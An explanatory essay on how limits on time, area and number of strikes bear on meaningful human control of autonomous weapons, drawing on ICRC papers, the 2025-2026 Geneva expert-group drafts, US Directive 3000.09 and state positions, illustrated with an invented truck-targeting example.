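# Time, distance and area limits that keep a human choice of target meaningful

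## What a target designation fixes, and what can change afterwards

A person designates a target by marking a particular object, group, place or area for a weapon to attack. The strike always comes later. With a rifle the delay is a fraction of a second, with a missile it may be minutes, and a weapon that circles over an area searching for something to hit may strike hours after anyone last gave it an instruction. As weapons have taken over more of the work of finding targets, diplomats, lawyers and soldiers have argued about how much delay and movement, and how large an area, can be allowed before a human choice no longer determines what the weapon hits. Much of the argument takes place in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons that meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A United Nations transcript records that the Group adopted its final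 report by consensus in September 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's parties could not agree that November on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

This invented example is used throughout. An operator watching a road through a drone's camera sees soldiers load ammunition crates into a canvas-sided truck of a make that local farmers and builders also drive. The truck pulls out, and the operator marks it and releases a weapon that arrives one minute later. By then the truck, at an ordinary road speed, has gone about a kilometre. Whether the operator's choice still governs the strike depends first on exactly what the operator marked.

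### Ways of marking the truck

The simplest way to designate a target is by coordinate, a point on the map. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works on weapons policy, described this method in *Target profiles* (2019) as applying force to a "where and when". A person judges that the intended target is at the chosen point, and the weapon goes there. No software has to recognise the target, so only the person's judgement connects the point to it. If the target is a moving truck, that judgement becomes wrong almost at once. A minute later the point may be empty tarmac, or a bus may have stopped there.

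Alternatively, the operator can lock a tracker onto the truck. Software then follows the truck from one video frame to the next and steers the weapon to wherever it has gone. The person has chosen one physical object, and the software has only to determine whether the shape it is following after sixty seconds is still the same truck. A bridge, a line of trees or another truck overtaking can be enough to make the software lose the truck or follow the wrong one.

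A box drawn on the video image is a similar instruction, but a vaguer one. The box contains the truck, some road and perhaps the bonnet of the car behind, so software has to work out which pixels make up the target. The software may then track that object, or it may treat the box as marking a patch of ground. The difference hardly matters while the truck stands still, but once the truck drives off, the weapon either follows it or searches the place it left. An operator who does not know which it will do has not really settled what the weapon will hit.

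The operator might also name a group, such as the four trucks that left the depot together. The machine then picks which of the four to strike, and it has to establish whether any truck it finds is one of them. Drafters in Geneva have had to decide how far such a group differs from a type of vehicle. In a United Nations transcript of the Group's session on 4 September 2026, the chair explained the phrase "specific group of targets" as a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, for example a particular formation. On this reading, the four trucks are a specific group, but a category such as "trucks of that make", within which the system itself finds the objects to hit, is not. Supplying only a category does not take the weapon outside the Group's description of an autonomous weapon.

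Finally, the operator may mark only a bounded area, such as the next five kilometres of road for the next ten minutes, and leave the weapon to strike a truck somewhere inside it. Nobody has chosen a particular truck, so engineers give the weapon a target profile to use in place of that choice.

### Target profiles and autonomous weapons

A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. In practice, it is a pattern of sensor readings that represents a type of target, such as a heat shape, a radar signature or the sound of a ship's engines. Article 36's plainest example is the landmine. A common anti-personnel mine has the profile "weight greater than 10 kg", which enemy soldiers meet, but so do civilians, vehicles and many animals. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg has a narrower profile, since fewer things press that hard on the ground. Neither profile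 exactly matches what the person who laid the mine wanted to hit. Article 36 describes a profile as only ever an approximation of intent, and the mismatch becomes more apparent as time passes and more objects come within the sensor's reach.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and develops the law of armed conflict, bases its definition of an autonomous weapon on the same idea. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, on the basis of a generalised target profile. Activation is the point from which the weapon can strike with no further human step. An engagement is one application of force to one target. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, and so do the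 automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, at least in some of their modes.

Navigation does not count towards autonomy in this sense, and the ICRC adds that "locking on" to a target a person has already defined does not count either. So an operator who puts a tracker on the truck is not using an autonomous weapon, but one who marks five kilometres of road is, quite possibly with the same munition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Geneva group, similarly covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target.

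The two cases differ in whether a person chose the object or only described it, but a weapon can switch from a chosen object to a described one during flight. Suppose the tracker loses the truck behind a barn and the software is built to search for something similar. If it finds a truck of the same size and colour, it may steer towards that truck because it fits the description, and the operator may never learn of the change.

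### Which truck, what it is, and who is near it

The operator who marks the truck judges that it is the one to hit, that it is a lawful target, and that the strike will not harm too many other people. Any of these judgements can turn out wrong while the others are still right. The weapon may hit the right truck after the army has handed it back to a farmer, or it may hit the right truck, still full of ammunition, beside a school bus.

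Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, the duty of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target beforehand and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. If the weapon in the example has a data link, an operator who sees the school bus draw alongside must try to call off the attack. If it has no link, the checks must be complete at launch, and the ICRC argues that the law may sometimes oblige an attacker to choose a weapon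 that permits intervention over one that does not.

These duties fall on people. States disagree about when an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins, but the ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can make the assessment. On that view, the person activating the weapon must be satisfied about every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Delay, movement and area each make this standard harder to meet in a different way.

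Delay alone does not change the target's identity, so if the truck stays parked, it is the same truck an hour later. Its legal status can change, though, because an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a target only while that use lasts. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds a civilian bus that carried troops for a while but had returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so their status is far steadier, and the ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects. The truck in the example is a common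 civilian make doing a military job, so its status can change as the bus's did. Even so, the army is unlikely to return it to civilian use within one minute. People can walk up to it in seconds, so over a short delay the operator's estimate of who else will be harmed is probably the first judgement to become inaccurate.

Movement affects the three judgements in a different order. The truck's status usually stays the same as it drives, because it is still carrying ammunition. Its identity becomes uncertain if the operator marked a coordinate, or if the tracker can confuse it with other traffic. Its surroundings change in any case, so a strike that the operator judged acceptable on an open road may take place in a village market. Better tracking solves the identity problem but does not protect bystanders, and it makes the weapon more likely to hit the truck while it is in the market.

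Enlarging the area weakens the operator's choice of target, because the weapon may strike anything inside it that fits the profile. In the ICRC's example, a weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over runs a high risk of striking similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing. Article 36 considers a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general and can strike only once, and notes that its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. If the marked stretch of road holds one army truck and four civilian ones, and the sensor accepts all five alike and is equally likely to meet any of them first, the weapon has a one-in-five chance of hitting the army truck, whatever the operator intended.

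The risk of striking the wrong object depends on how many look-alikes the area holds, a look-alike being any object other than the chosen one that the sensor would accept. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is not very likely to trigger a weapon built around the signature of a particular type of military submarine. Such a weapon might search a large expanse of sea with less risk of error than a truck-seeking weapon on a few hundred metres of busy road. Size also matters because, as Article 36 points out, the wider the area and the longer the weapon operates, the less detailed a commander's information about the area is likely to be. A person can hardly foresee the harm from a strike in a place they know almost nothing about.

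### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which people must know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase's first use to a 2013 report by Article 36 on British policy towards autonomous weapons. The report required that the operator and those who plan the attack have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing the target and the weapon's likely effects, that a person start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

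The word "meaningful" excludes human participation that gives no real control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That person takes part in every shot but does not meaningfully control what happens. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, derives the requirement for meaningful control from two premises: that force applied by a machine with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without awareness of the situation, does not amount to control.

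Roff's paper also requires a person to activate the weapon while the information they are acting on is still relevant. It does not fix how long that is. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting, and the paper leaves open how far away the human may be in time or distance. It requires human judgement to apply to each individual attack, so a general order from higher up is not enough, but it acknowledges that the law does not define how widely spread or how prolonged a single attack may be. A minute's flight towards one truck is a single attack under any definition, but a day's search for trucks along a whole road might count as one attack or as twenty. If it counts as one, a single human decision in the morning would have to cover all of it.

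People also disagree about whether "meaningful human control" adds anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish those who treat it as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with existing rules from those who treat it as a further requirement, which a weapon could fail even while satisfying every other rule. The first group will ask only whether the operator could lawfully launch at the truck, given what was known at the time, while the second will also ask whether the operator's choice still determined what the weapon attacked when it arrived.

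There are four current answers to that question. The ICRC wants binding rules that limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over how large an area and with how many strikes. Others would leave such limits to the commander, for one of two reasons. One, held by Horowitz and Scharre, is that an informed decision at launch is enough control, even over weapons that nobody can recall. The other, which Türkiye gave at the United Nations meeting in September 2026, is that existing law does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under the third answer, the test is whether the weapon hits the same object or group that a person chose, however long or far it has travelled. The chair's reading of "specific group of targets" offers some support for this approach. The fourth and most demanding answer requires human approval at the moment of attack. It draws on a standard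 proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of calling the attack off quickly.

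## The case for binding limits on time, area and number of strikes

The ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons in a position paper of May 2021, and has since set out the legal reasoning at greater length. The fullest version is its October 2025 paper, which the ICRC later reissued with an executive summary. The ICRC does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

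1. People, and not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after activation, so the person using it must make that judgement beforehand.
3. That person must therefore be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.
4. Nobody can do this unless tight limits apply to what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and how often.
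5. States should therefore adopt binding rules that require such limits.

### From human judgement to limits

The claim that people must judge whether an attack is lawful rests on the wording of the law. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the written rules on attacks, requires some precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean human beings. Software may carry out technical tasks such as measuring a shape or a heat pattern, but in the ICRC's view a person must still decide whether the object is a military objective and whether the software is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

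The Geneva group provisionally agreed in its draft of December 2025 that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Israel infers less from this than the ICRC does. Its delegate argued at the group's last session that humanitarian law does not require human determination, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The delegate also argued that the text should fix the legal outcome and leave states to choose how they reach it. On that view, a weapon that never hit the wrong thing would be lawful however little its user had thought. This is hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, which concerns the harm and advantage that people expect before they attack. The United Kingdom's delegate made a similar point, saying that Article 57 of the Protocol requires judgements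 about expected effects.

The claim that human judgement must come before activation is less secure. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose which object will trigger a strike, and probably will not know when or where it will happen. But the ICRC itself reports that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. An operator who can stop a strike can still make legal judgements after activation. Norway relied on this point in September 2026, when it objected to wording that seemed to treat a determination before activation as enough. Its delegate said that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change, and that they must remain able to act on their conclusions.

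Singapore had already objected to a similar Irish proposal. Its delegate said that an air-defence system may meet incoming threats within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to intervene usefully. The two positions are compatible, because supervision weakens the premise for a slow weapon with a reliable data link but not for one that has lost its link or strikes faster than anyone can react. For those weapons, the judgement at activation is the only one a person will make.

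A user can be satisfied about every possible strike without predicting each one. The ICRC asks users to allow for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. Singapore's delegate pointed out that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, and Canada's suggested the phrase "effects that can be reasonably anticipated". There may be less disagreement here than the debate suggests, though the standard is still demanding. According to the ICRC, anyone who activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, or who could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, has launched an indiscriminate attack.

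In the road example, an operator who releases a weapon to strike any truck of that make along five kilometres of road can reasonably expect it to encounter a farmer's truck. On the ICRC's view, this attack is unlawful, and cutting the search from ten minutes to two would probably not make it lawful. Limits on time and area cannot make up for a target profile that also matches civilian objects likely to be there. The ICRC therefore wants these limits in addition to a restriction on the types of target, and also wants to confine these weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

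To predict what a weapon will do, its user needs to know how it reacts to a given object and which objects it will encounter. Limits on time and area help mainly with the second. They do little to make a weapon predictable if nobody can explain its reactions or if it keeps learning after activation. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. A short time limit does make a weapon's reactions somewhat easier to predict. The ICRC notes that darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures can affect a sensor, and a user can forecast these better for the next ten minutes than for the next day.

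The road example shows why a limit on area needs a limit on time. Even a weapon confined to a short stretch of road will encounter many vehicles if it stays there long enough. Suppose that vehicles travel at one kilometre a minute and that each kilometre of road holds two of them on average, counting both directions. A weapon that watches *L* kilometres for *T* minutes will encounter about 2 × (*L* + *T*) vehicles, because 2*L* are there at the start and two more enter every minute. For five kilometres and ten minutes, the total is 30. Extending the stretch to fifty kilometres raises the total to 120, but keeping the weapon on the original five kilometres for eight hours raises it to 970. These figures are invented and real traffic is more uneven, but the number of encounters should grow with time wherever objects move through an area.

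A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm if the user's prediction was wrong, although it does not make any single strike easier to predict. If each strike carried an independent 5 per cent risk of hitting something protected, a weapon allowed ten strikes would have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which strengthens the case for a cap. A weapon whose target profile matches school buses may make the same mistake at every opportunity until it runs out of time or munitions. Norway's delegate said that limiting the number of engagements a weapon can carry out before someone reauthorises it is a very practical way to keep its results in line with what the commander intended.

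The limits must be tighter where more objects resemble the target, so a user could give a weapon that seeks submarines at sea more time and area than one that seeks trucks on a busy road. The argument therefore supports requiring limits that fit the circumstances, but it does not by itself establish specific figures.

### Why existing law might not be enough

Someone could accept the argument so far and still see no need for a treaty. If the law already forbids people to activate a weapon whose strikes they cannot foresee, commanders must already set whatever limits foresight requires. Israel holds that existing law is sufficient. Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory committee for the November conference that states themselves should choose the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference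 of the High Contracting Parties*.

The ICRC answers that users and developers need clarity about what the law demands of them. This argument seems stronger for developers, because a commander can decline to use a weapon that has no timer but cannot add one in the field. A treaty could require manufacturers and procurement officials to provide a timer years earlier, when no particular attack is planned and the rules on attacks give them little specific guidance. Austria's delegate added that without common rules, each state will arrive at its own interpretation, and the differences could undermine the law's application.

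The ICRC also argues from current practice. Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of them only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep civilians out, and many of the weapons are fixed in place. Binding limits would therefore change little about how armed forces use these weapons now. The ICRC fears that practice is already loosening as militaries develop swarms, offensive loitering munitions (weapons that circle while they look for a target) and systems for a wider range of targets. Opponents can reply that armed forces already restrict themselves without a treaty. However, armed forces used landmines, which are simple autonomous weapons, with far less restraint, until the humanitarian consequences led states to restrict them and many states to ban the anti-personnel kind.

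States have sometimes restricted a weapon before it spread. The ICRC cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets and the later protocol against blinding lasers. These show that states can act early, but each bans a narrowly defined weapon, so they are weaker evidence that states can agree on how long a very broad class of weapons may operate, and over what area.

### What counts as one attack

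Most of the rules behind the argument apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. It is unclear how this definition applies to a weapon that strikes several times after one activation. The whole operation might be one attack, or each strike might be a separate attack. The attack might begin when a person activates the weapon, or only when the weapon selects something to hit.

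The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack and when an attack begins. It proposes that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, even if it fires several times at once, and that each attack begins when the weapon is activated.

Under this combination, if a weapon activated in the morning makes three strikes in the afternoon, all three attacks began at activation, when nobody knew what the targets would be or how many strikes there would be. The ICRC accepts this odd result because it regards activation as the last point at which a person can make the assessment that the law requires. It also finds support in Amended Protocol II, the part of the 1980 convention that deals with mines. Several of the protocol's rules resemble the usual rules on attacks, and they apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine,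 before anyone steps on it.

When an attack begins matters because it affects what the user must do afterwards. Opponents could reply that the duties to plan carefully and verify targets already fall on people before an attack. But the ICRC holds that people must also keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack itself, and that instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own. If the attack begins at activation, a weapon that searches for eight hours is carrying out an eight-hour attack. For as long as feasible, its user must keep gathering information and try to cancel any strike that has become unlawful. Longer searches therefore place a greater burden on any force that takes this duty seriously.

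Counting each strike separately also settles whether a day's search along a road is one attack or twenty, which Roff and Moyes left open in 2016. If the search produces twenty strikes, the ICRC counts twenty attacks. All twenty may still follow from one decision in the morning, but that decision has to be good enough for each of them.

The difference is clearest in judgements of proportionality. Suppose a commander expects a weapon to destroy four army trucks, one of which usually parks beside a school. If the whole operation counts as one attack, the commander may weigh the expected harm at the school against the advantage of destroying all four trucks. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the advantage of destroying the truck parked there must alone justify the expected harm at the school, and it may well not.

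Ten states, among them Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have stated that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this when strikes are closely related. In its example, a force sends loitering weapons against several radars to disable one air-defence system, and may assess the value of each strike in light of that aim. Strikes on four unrelated trucks that happen to use the same road would not qualify. In the ICRC's view, even an attack considered as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. So a state that rejects the strike-by-strike reading still needs some boundary in time and space, or it cannot say which strikes and harms belong to the attack it is assessing.

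### The limits in the Geneva drafts

The Geneva group endorsed such limits before the ICRC published its 2025 paper. The group reported in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of a weapon's operations, according to the summary in dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's parties then asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group met formally for thirty days on this task over three years, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a rolling text in 2024.

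Paragraph III.7 of the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 includes these limits in a list of measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Under point B, the people responsible for a weapon's use should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by restricting the scale of the operation. The draft defines scale to include the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously. Under point E, states should limit the weapon's operation to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to military objects.

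A commander who could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects across a whole province would largely satisfy point B. Point E calls for a boundary in every case, but it has no test for the boundary's size beyond the general aim of minimising civilian harm. Points C and D would help make such limits effective. Point C would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, so it could not widen its own search area. Point D calls for timely deactivation, or for a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, which would help enforce a limit on duration. The draft records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole was agreed.

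*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which the chair showed observers, including campaign groups, his team's changes. According to a United Nations transcript, he circulated a first draft of the final report on 7 July and a revised draft for the last session. On 28 August, three days before that session opened, the ICRC published a working paper on the elements it considers critical for a legally binding instrument.

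By the time delegates discussed the measures in the final week, the list was in paragraph 38, and point B still included duration and geographical scope but no longer included the number of engagements. Ireland, Portugal, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway accepted that the general phrase "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Nigeria warned that the deletion would weaken a carefully balanced package.

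The draft may also have dropped the separate clause on a perimeter. The ICRC's delegate described point A as covering human judgement and points B to D as covering control, and did not mention a point E. The delegate also asked the group to restore an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature.

Delegations argued at greater length over whether the list imposed any duties. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. According to the United Nations transcript, Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations, while Israel called them practical tools and proposed introducing them with "can include, where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The ICRC insisted that all of them were required. Its delegate noted that the word "can"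 already qualified point B, so the user had to be able to limit the operation but did not necessarily have to limit it. The delegate argued that weakening this minimum any further would make it meaningless.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but judged its description of an autonomous weapon, which is based on what a system is capable of doing, only a mixed success. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record an interpretation of paragraph 36D, on mission parameters. The clause on that subject had been point C in December, so some version of the list was still in the text on the last evening, though the group had renumbered and rearranged it. The United Nations transcript of that statement also includes examples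 of paragraphs that use the word "must", but paragraph 36 is not one of them.

When the chair presented the adopted report the following week, he said that it required control and human judgement and specified relevant measures. He did not mention duration, area or the number of engagements. Austria's delegate said that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but did not say which paragraphs. Duration and geographical scope probably survived, since they were in the list that week and had wide support. The survival of the number of engagements and the defined perimeter is much more doubtful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concludes that the report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

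### The November 2026 mandate

The group recommended that the convention's parties endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Supporters of a treaty wanted that decision to start negotiations. In October, seven countries proposed twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, pointed to signs of broad political support, including a resolution that 163 countries had backed on 29 October.

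The parties gave the expert group until 2028 to continue drafting a regulatory text and to recommend what legal force it should have, but they did not agree to negotiate a protocol, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to a Reuters report published in The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Reuters attributed the weakened outcome to Russian opposition. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

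The new mandate keeps the duration and area clauses under discussion but does not make them legally binding. A state that ignores them before 2028 breaks no new rule, though it may still break the existing rules from which the ICRC derives them.

### Limits without numbers

None of the Geneva drafts states a maximum period, area or number of strikes. A commander could set a limit of thirty days and a thousand square kilometres and claim to have complied. An outsider could object only that nobody can foresee a weapon's effects over that much time and space. One can reasonably doubt that such a rule binds anyone. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged to the group that the measures contain no precise limit on area or time and that their details will vary from case to case, but maintained that every one of them is required.

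Other parts of the law of armed conflict bind states without numbers. The Protocol does not quantify "excessive" civilian harm or "feasible" precautions, yet a commander can break either rule. A duty to limit duration and area would work in a similar way, and some breaches would be easy to recognise. If a force released a weapon with no time limit, investigators could establish the breach from its orders and the weapon's settings without deciding how long is too long. Someone would also have to choose each limit, and investigators could later ask that person for reasons. If the operator in the road example had set eight hours, investigators could compare the setting with the traffic and ask how anyone expected to foresee which of 970 vehicles the weapon would hit.

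A single numerical limit would not suit every autonomous weapon. Ten minutes may be too long for a weapon used on a road and needlessly short for one waiting for a submarine in empty water. States have agreed on numerical limits for narrower classes of weapon, including some mines, so such limits are possible where a weapon is used in much the same way each time. They might be harder to agree on for autonomous weapons, which range from ship defences to loitering drones. A time limit could also do harm if commanders treated it as permission to use the whole period whatever the circumstances.

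A weakness of the reply is that it assumes a duty to set limits. In December 2025, the measures were ones that states "should" ensure. The ICRC itself read the September draft as requiring only that a user be able to limit the operation. Under Israel's proposed wording, setting any limit would be optional, and adding a figure would not make it binding. Supporters of binding limits therefore have more to gain from the word "must" than from a number, and they will need consensus on it in a group that includes the states that opposed binding rules in November.

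## The case for leaving the limits to the commander

Some governments and former officials argue that because it is hard to name a figure, there should be no new rule at all. They say the danger of a long search depends on what else is in the area, which a commander can find out and a treaty drafter cannot. One example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The mine listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. It ignored surface ships, friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, and according to Work there were no civilian objects at that depth, so a longer wait added very little risk. By contrast,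 on the traffic assumed earlier, a truck-seeking weapon that watches one kilometre of road for an hour will encounter about 122 vehicles. A one-hour limit on all weapons would have made the mine useless and done almost nothing to make the road safer.

Existing law also already covers long searches over a busy road. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. That rule probably prohibits letting a weapon search for trucks over busy traffic for an hour, but it doesn't prohibit letting one wait in empty water for the same time.

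The ICRC does not propose a single worldwide figure either, so the disagreement is about whether commanders should owe anyone outside their own chain of command a duty to set suitable limits. Anyone who would leave the limits to commanders therefore needs a reason to think that national rules make them choose well. The United States has the longest record to examine.

### Time and area in US Directive 3000.09

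The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office later rewrote it calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The rewritten version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no maximum time or area. It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with "commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. "Engagement" here covers more than the strike. Work uses the term for the whole sequence of actions that ends in an attack.

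In the road example, the commander would set the limits, say five kilometres and ten minutes, and the engineers would build in what the weapon does when it reaches either one. After ten minutes without finding a truck, the weapon could request the operator's approval to continue. If it had lost its data link, it would have to stop searching. The directive therefore determines what a weapon does when it reaches a limit, but lets the commander choose the limit.

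The 2012 text covered only time. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the revision added a limit on area and allowed for other constraints. He also noted that it softened one requirement, since the Pentagon's measures previously had to "ensure" the result and now need only provide "sufficient confidence." The directive does not apply to mines, so its clause on time and area would not have covered CAPTOR or most of the other weapons that wait longest for a target.

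The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The memorandum gives no instruction about time or area, but it requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. Read literally, this is stricter than the present directive for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), concerned that the directive might be loosened, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed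 testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A government can rewrite a directive far more easily than it can leave or amend a treaty. That flexibility helps if technology changes quickly, but it also means that other states cannot rely on the clause.

### The CNAS principles

Work supports the directive, but he thought it gave too little guidance on how a person's decision to use a weapon relates to what the weapon then does. His seven principles are mostly about the decision to launch. Only people, under a responsible chain of command, may start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and they cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. They must know enough about the weapon's performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether noncombatants are in the engagement area. The weapon may then complete the sequence without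 further oversight, within authorised bounds that include limits on space and time. Commanders must act if they obtain evidence that a weapon may be behaving unexpectedly or unlawfully, and any unintended attack on noncombatants calls for an investigation.

Work's sixth principle addresses the central question most directly. He considers human judgement sufficient if the weapon selects its target as part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to carry out a lawful attack, but he gives no test for when the tie stops being direct. A strike on the truck one minute after launch clearly meets the standard. If the weapon finds its first truck in the eighth hour of a search, however, only the target profile and the programmed limits connect the strike to the original decision, and it is hard to say whether that connection is direct enough.

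The requirement for information seems to limit the search more. To meet it over eight hours, an operator would need a good idea of who will be using the road that evening. The ICRC asks for something similar from a person who activates an autonomous weapon. Work and the ICRC differ more over enforcement, since Work wanted the Pentagon to adopt his principles as policy and hoped they would become a foundation for international norms.

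### The positions of the United States, Russia and Türkiye

Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" at the Geneva group's March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this phrase was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella wrote this account for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty.

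Whether a standard uses the word "judgement" or "control" matters for delay, because a person can exercise judgement before launch and then have no further influence on the weapon, while "control" suggests continuing influence. The directive also uses "judgment", requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels" of it. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The words "good faith" could loosen the standard further, since they might protect a commander who sincerely but foolishly allowed a weapon eight hours, although the word "care" would count against that reading.

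On the day the group finished its work in September, three diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group did agree that evening. In a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate refers to the text's phrase as "control and human judgment". That wording keeps "control" but attaches "human" only to "judgment", which looks like a compromise with the American position.

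Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States rejected. Its delegate told the preparatory committee for the November conference that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, according to another United Nations transcript. But Russia also wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control, so in practice its position on time and area limits is much the same as that of the United States. Neither government would let an outside body decide that eight hours is too long. The Russian delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the negative effects of their use, which would count against restricting them in advance.

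Türkiye gave the most detailed legal reasoning. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law, and rejected any reading that would require states to share source code. Türkiye reads the paragraph about mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised beforehand. If a single authorisation is enough for as long as the weapon stays within its parameters, a commander could in principle authorise a whole day's search in the morning.

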